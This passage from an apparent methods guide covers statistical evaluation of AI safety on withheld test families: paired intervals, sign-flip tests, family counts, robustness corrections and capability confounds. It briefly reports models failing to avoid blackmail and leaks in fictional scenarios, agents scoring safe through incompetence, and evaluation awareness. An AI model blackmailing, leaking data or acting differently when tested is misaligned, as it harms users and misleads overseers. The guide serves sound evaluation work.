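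The narrow interval suits a claim about only these six families, such as one in a contract that lists them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) and accuracy on the larger set of similar questions (generalized accuracy). Some pairs of models in its data differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim about unseen families generalizes further, from new questions to new kinds of question.

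### The interval for the paired difference

Both models faced the same families, so the evaluator should analyse the differences instead of comparing two separate averages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for questions, and the same reasoning works for families. With $s_d$ as the standard deviation of the family differences, the interval is

$$\bar d \pm t_{G-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

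1. The differences are −5, −4, 18, −5, 14 and 0, and their mean is 3.
2. Their squared distances from 3 are 64, 49, 225, 64, 121 and 9, which add up to 532.
3. Dividing by $G - 1 = 5$ gives 106.4, and the square root gives $s_d = 10.3$.
4. The standard error is $10.3/\sqrt{6} = 4.2$ points.
5. For a 95% interval with five degrees of freedom, $t = 2.57$, so the margin is 10.8 points.

The interval runs from about −8 to 14. Model A could be considerably safer or considerably less safe than B on the average unseen family, so the test has not established the reversal. With unlimited items per family, the margin of error would still be 10.6 points.

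Pairing the results by family reduces the standard error only from 4.8 to 4.2 points. The two models' failure rates have a correlation of 0.91 across families, but B's rates vary so little that subtracting them from A's removes little of the variation.

Miller also recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust an item-level analysis for items that belong together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, they were three times as large as the unadjusted ones. But DROP has 588 passages, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, while *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, says no single number is safe. The guide includes the calculation above, which reduces each family to one number, among its methods for small numbers of clusters, but warns that even the intervals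 from these methods are often too narrow.

Three quick checks show how fragile the 3-point difference is:

- **Remove one family at a time.** Without W3, both models average 9.6% and the difference disappears.
- **Merge families that may be one.** If W3 and W5 turn out to rely on the same mechanism, their average counts once and the difference falls to 0.4 points.
- **Flip the signs.** If neither model were safer in general, each family's difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Of the 64 ways to assign signs to the six differences, 36 give an average at least as far from zero as 3 points, so $p = 0.56$.

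*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses the sign-flip test on its 100 tasks and corrects for the number of models it compares. But with only five families, the smallest possible two-sided $p$ is $2/32$, or about 0.06, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% level.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* also repeats every task five times and reports how much the total score varies between runs. That interval covers only the model's randomness on a fixed set of tasks, so a reader who mistakes it for uncertainty about new tasks or new families will be far too confident.

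Failure rates within a single family need their own intervals, and the textbook formula can fail there too. It gives an interval of zero width for a model with no failures in 50 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 failures in 50, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 7%.

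### How many families would be enough

If the differences keep a standard deviation of 10.3 points, the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of families:

| Families | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | ±10.8 points |
| 19 | ±5 points |
| 48 | ±3 points |
| 105 | ±2 points |

With 48 families, the margin of error would equal the observed difference of 3 points. But even if the true difference is 3 points, the estimate will fall below 3 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. The test would need about 95 families to have an 80% chance of excluding zero.

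These numbers are rough, because six families also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 6 to 25 points, so a margin of error of 5 points could require anywhere from 9 families to about 100. A sensible plan is to recalculate the number needed after the first dozen or so families, and to base the decision to stop on the margin of error, never on which model is ahead.

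Few evaluators can write 48 good families, but most could spend their budget better. If a new family costs as much as $k$ extra items, the most efficient number of items per family is

$$n^* = \sqrt{k\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\tau^2}}.$$

In the example, $\sigma_w^2/\tau^2$ is about 18.7. If a new family costs as much as 200 items, $n^*$ is about 61. The budget for six families of 500 items would then cover 16 families of 60 items, and the margin would fall from 10.8 to about 6.2 points. In a real example from Hardy and colleagues, running about 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks would cost about $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and would still give a reliability of about 0.71.

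Passing on a few families is also weak evidence that a model will pass on others. Suppose a model passes all six families by the evaluator's standard. If it would fail a share $q$ of all such families, the chance of six passes is $(1-q)^6$, which stays above 5% until $q$ reaches 39%. The result is therefore compatible with failure on more than a third of similar families. Ruling out a share of 10% at the same 5% level takes 29 passes with no failures.

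### What each summary leaves out

Adding an invented Model C, which is bad at everything, shows why no single summary is enough:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published failure rate | 2% | 8% | 40% |
| Mean withheld failure rate | 13% | 10% | 41% |
| Worst withheld family | 30% | 12% | 44% |
| Generalization gap | 11 points | 2 points | 1 point |

Model C has the smallest generalization gap but is by far the most dangerous. Its gap is small because it already fails everywhere and has little room to get worse. A developer could also shrink the gap by making a model worse on the published tests. The gap is useful for detecting patched coverage, but an evaluator should never rank models by it or report it without the two failure rates used to calculate it.

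Gaps need intervals as well. If the published rate of 2% is exact, the t-interval for Model A's gap runs from −1 to 23 points, even though A did worse than 2% on every withheld family. The t-interval assumes a roughly symmetrical spread, so the high rates on W3 and W5 widen it in both directions. The sign-flip test, by contrast, gives $p = 0.03$. When two reasonable methods disagree like this, it is better to print all six rates than to choose the method that gives the preferred answer.

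The mean suits someone who expects many unfamiliar conditions and cares about the total number of failures, but that total also includes failures on familiar inputs. If a share $u$ of inputs comes from unfamiliar families, Model A fails on $2 + 11u$ percent of all inputs and Model B on $8 + 2u$ percent. These rates are equal at $u = 2/3$, so even if the means for the withheld families were exactly right, A would fail less often overall as long as fewer than two-thirds of the inputs were unfamiliar.

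The failure rate on the worst family matters more when a single weakness could cause a disaster. Model A has two serious weaknesses, whereas model B's rates differ by about as much as chance would produce with 500 items per family, so B may well fail at about 10% everywhere. However, the worst family's failure rate tends to rise with the number of families tested, which penalises evaluators who test more thoroughly. It is also very noisy in small tests. With only 20 items per family, a model that truly fails 10% of the time on all six families has a 58% chance of failing at least 20% of the items in one of them. The evaluator should retest the worst family with fresh items before publishing its rate.

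Results by distance from training can explain a reversal that the mean only reports. Suppose the distance measures described earlier put the six families in this order:

| Nearest to furthest | W4 | W1 | W2 | W6 | W5 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Model B | 8% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 12% |

Ordering the families by distance from the training data shows that A is safer near it and B is safer far from it, so the mean failure rates depend on how many near and far families the evaluator wrote. Real curves may be less tidy. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, some training methods did better than ordinary training under heavy noise but worse under light noise. Training on steeply rotated digits sometimes made a classifier worse on slightly rotated ones. The evaluator has to fix the order before seeing the failure rates, because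 sorting by A's failures would produce a rising curve for A from any data.

### Robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

Taori and colleagues call $\rho$, their measure from the section on carry-over, *effective robustness*. It corrects a model's accuracy under shift for its ordinary accuracy. In their example, one classifier falls from 80% to 75% after a shift and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, so its lead comes from its higher ordinary accuracy rather than from robustness.

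On ImageNetV2, the line that gives the expected accuracy fits 78 standard classifiers almost perfectly. To apply this to Models A and B, suppose earlier models that failed 2% of the published tests typically failed 6% of the withheld ones, and those that failed 8% typically failed 15%. Model A's failure rate on the withheld tests is then 7 percentage points higher than expected, and Model B's is 5 points lower.

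A model can have high effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted data than it would be without robustness training. Adversarially trained classifiers averaged 6.7 points above the line on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted very low accuracy for them on the shifted frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the shifted accuracy with the training minus the shifted accuracy without it, and ask for both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

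Safety tests make this correction harder, because a stronger model can score better or worse for reasons unrelated to caution. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a capability score from 12 ordinary benchmarks and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with it. The capability score had a rank correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, a test of how well a chatbot's answers please a judge. A developer could report progress on such a benchmark just by training a larger model.

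On other tests, capability is associated with worse behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more did better at customer-service tasks (a rank correlation of 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Scoring rules can also favour weak models. In the study, the AgentHarm benchmark subtracted points for each part of a harmful task that an agent completed, so an agent too incompetent to finish would look safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the least knowledgeable models, had the best score. But Mistral-Nemo, which knew even less, scored far worse, so incompetence cannot fully explain the result.

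An evaluator therefore needs a separate line for each family, and enough models to fit it. Wang and colleagues first saw a strong trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. With only a handful of comparable models, it is safer to show capability and failure rate side by side than to publish a corrected score. The report has to include the uncorrected rate anyway, because users experience the failures whatever their cause.

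### Whether the tested families resemble future ones

Every interval in this section assumes that the tested families are a random draw, or close to one, from the families the model will encounter. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) proves that averaging over $n$ independently drawn tasks cuts the error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, but the proof depends on such a draw. Nobody has a list of future shifts to draw from, so evaluators test the families they can think of, often after reading the same papers. These families may resemble one another more than they resemble the shift that causes the next real failure. The calculated interval would then be too narrow or centred in the wrong place.

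Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from a test: the sample must be large enough, the inputs must represent those in use, and good results must extend beyond the items tested. A larger sample satisfies only the first. Hardy and colleagues similarly caution that their projections cover new benchmarks like the existing ones, not every real use.

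Evaluators can weaken the assumption by writing rules for, say, 30 candidate families and choosing at random which to build. The interval then applies at least to those 30. They can also check how often last year's intervals contained the average failure rate on families that appeared afterwards. I know of no better way to justify the intervals than a record of such checks, which takes years to build.

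We can also calculate how much an unrepresentative sample could matter. Suppose 10% of future inputs come from families very unlike the tested ones, where the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. With a 13% failure rate on the tested families, Model A could have an overall rate anywhere from $0.9 \times 13\% = 11.7\%$ to 21.7%. Model B's could be anywhere from 9% to 19%. These ranges overlap heavily even before adding sampling error.

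### A proposal to bound the effect of unobserved variables

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, try to get tighter bounds by making some assumptions. They start from a common way to predict performance after a shift without labelled data from the new conditions. This method uses labelled examples from the old conditions and gives more weight to those that resemble examples from the new conditions. It fails if the old and new examples also differ in something that the numerical representation of the text leaves out, such as who wrote it or the logic of a problem.

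Their worst case adds a penalty to the weighted estimate:

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{adjusted loss} + r\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The evaluator can estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from data. $\sigma$ is the error left over when predicting the model's loss from the observed features, and $\nu$ grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three quantities describe the missing variables. $C_Y$ is how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, $C_D$ is how much they would change the weights, and $r$ is how closely those two effects go together. The evaluator can't measure these three without the missing variables, so has to assume values. One way to find plausible values is to hide some observed features and see how strong their effect would have been.

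In an invented example, the adjusted failure rate is 10%, with $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\nu = 1.5$. The worst-case rate is about 12% if the product $r\,C_Y\,C_D$ is 0.05, and 19% if it is 0.2.

Lin and colleagues tested the bound with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on altered versions of those problems. The usual adjustment overestimated performance on the altered problems, especially those whose underlying logic had changed. The bound reached the true performance once the assumed strength was high enough. But the researchers used the correct answers to the altered problems to find that strength, and an evaluator would not have those answers for a future shift. In their training experiments, the most useful value of the product was about 0.8 on one dataset and 0.06 on another, so a value taken from another dataset could be badly wrong.

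A more basic obstacle to using the bound for unseen families is that it requires *overlap*, meaning that anything that can occur under the new conditions must have had some chance of occurring under the old ones. If every labelled photograph shows a clear day, fog breaks this requirement, because no weighting of clear photographs produces a foggy one. The method also needs unlabelled examples from the new conditions. It suits a known change in the mix of familiar inputs, with some of the causes hidden, much better than a new kind of attack. The bound can't replace a test on withheld families when the attack is new.

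### From the pattern of results to a conclusion

The table assumes that the items, judge and refusals have passed the earlier checks. Older reference models help separate difficulty from patching. If the evaluator controls training, the inclusion gain separates them more directly.

| Pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Low failure on published families and on many varied withheld ones, with a narrow interval | Good behaviour extends to families like those tested |
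| Low failure on both, but only a few withheld families | No weakness found so far; a large share of similar families could still cause failures |
| Low published and high withheld failure, with no such gap in older models | Patched coverage is likely, though the developer may not have trained on the tests |
| Low published and high withheld failure, with a similar gap in older models | The withheld families are probably harder; no clear sign of patching |
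| High failure on both | The model is unsafe in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, however small the gap |
| Low average, with one confirmed bad family | The model is not robust in general, and the average does not describe that family |
| The order of two models reverses, but the paired interval includes zero | No ranking on unseen families |
| The paired interval excludes zero, and the result survives removing any one family | One model is safer on average across families like these |
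| Failure falls only as much as greater capability predicts | The newer model fails less; no evidence of extra robustness |

A report on Models A and B could state the result like this:

> Models A and B answered the same 500 items in each of six withheld families. The evaluator fixed the families and scoring rules before testing and found no earlier publication of the same mechanisms. The mean failure rate was 13% for A (range across families 3% to 30%) and 10% for B (8% to 12%), a difference of 3 points with a 95% interval from −8 to 14. On published tests, the rates were 2% for A and 8% for B. These results do not establish which model is safer on unseen families. The difference between the models on the withheld families depends on families W3 and W5, and disappears without W3. The interval also treats the six families as a random sample of those the models will encounter, but the evaluator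 chose them by judgment and cannot confirm this. The appendix lists every family's results, the discarded items, the judge's error rates, wrongful refusals and signs of evaluation awareness.
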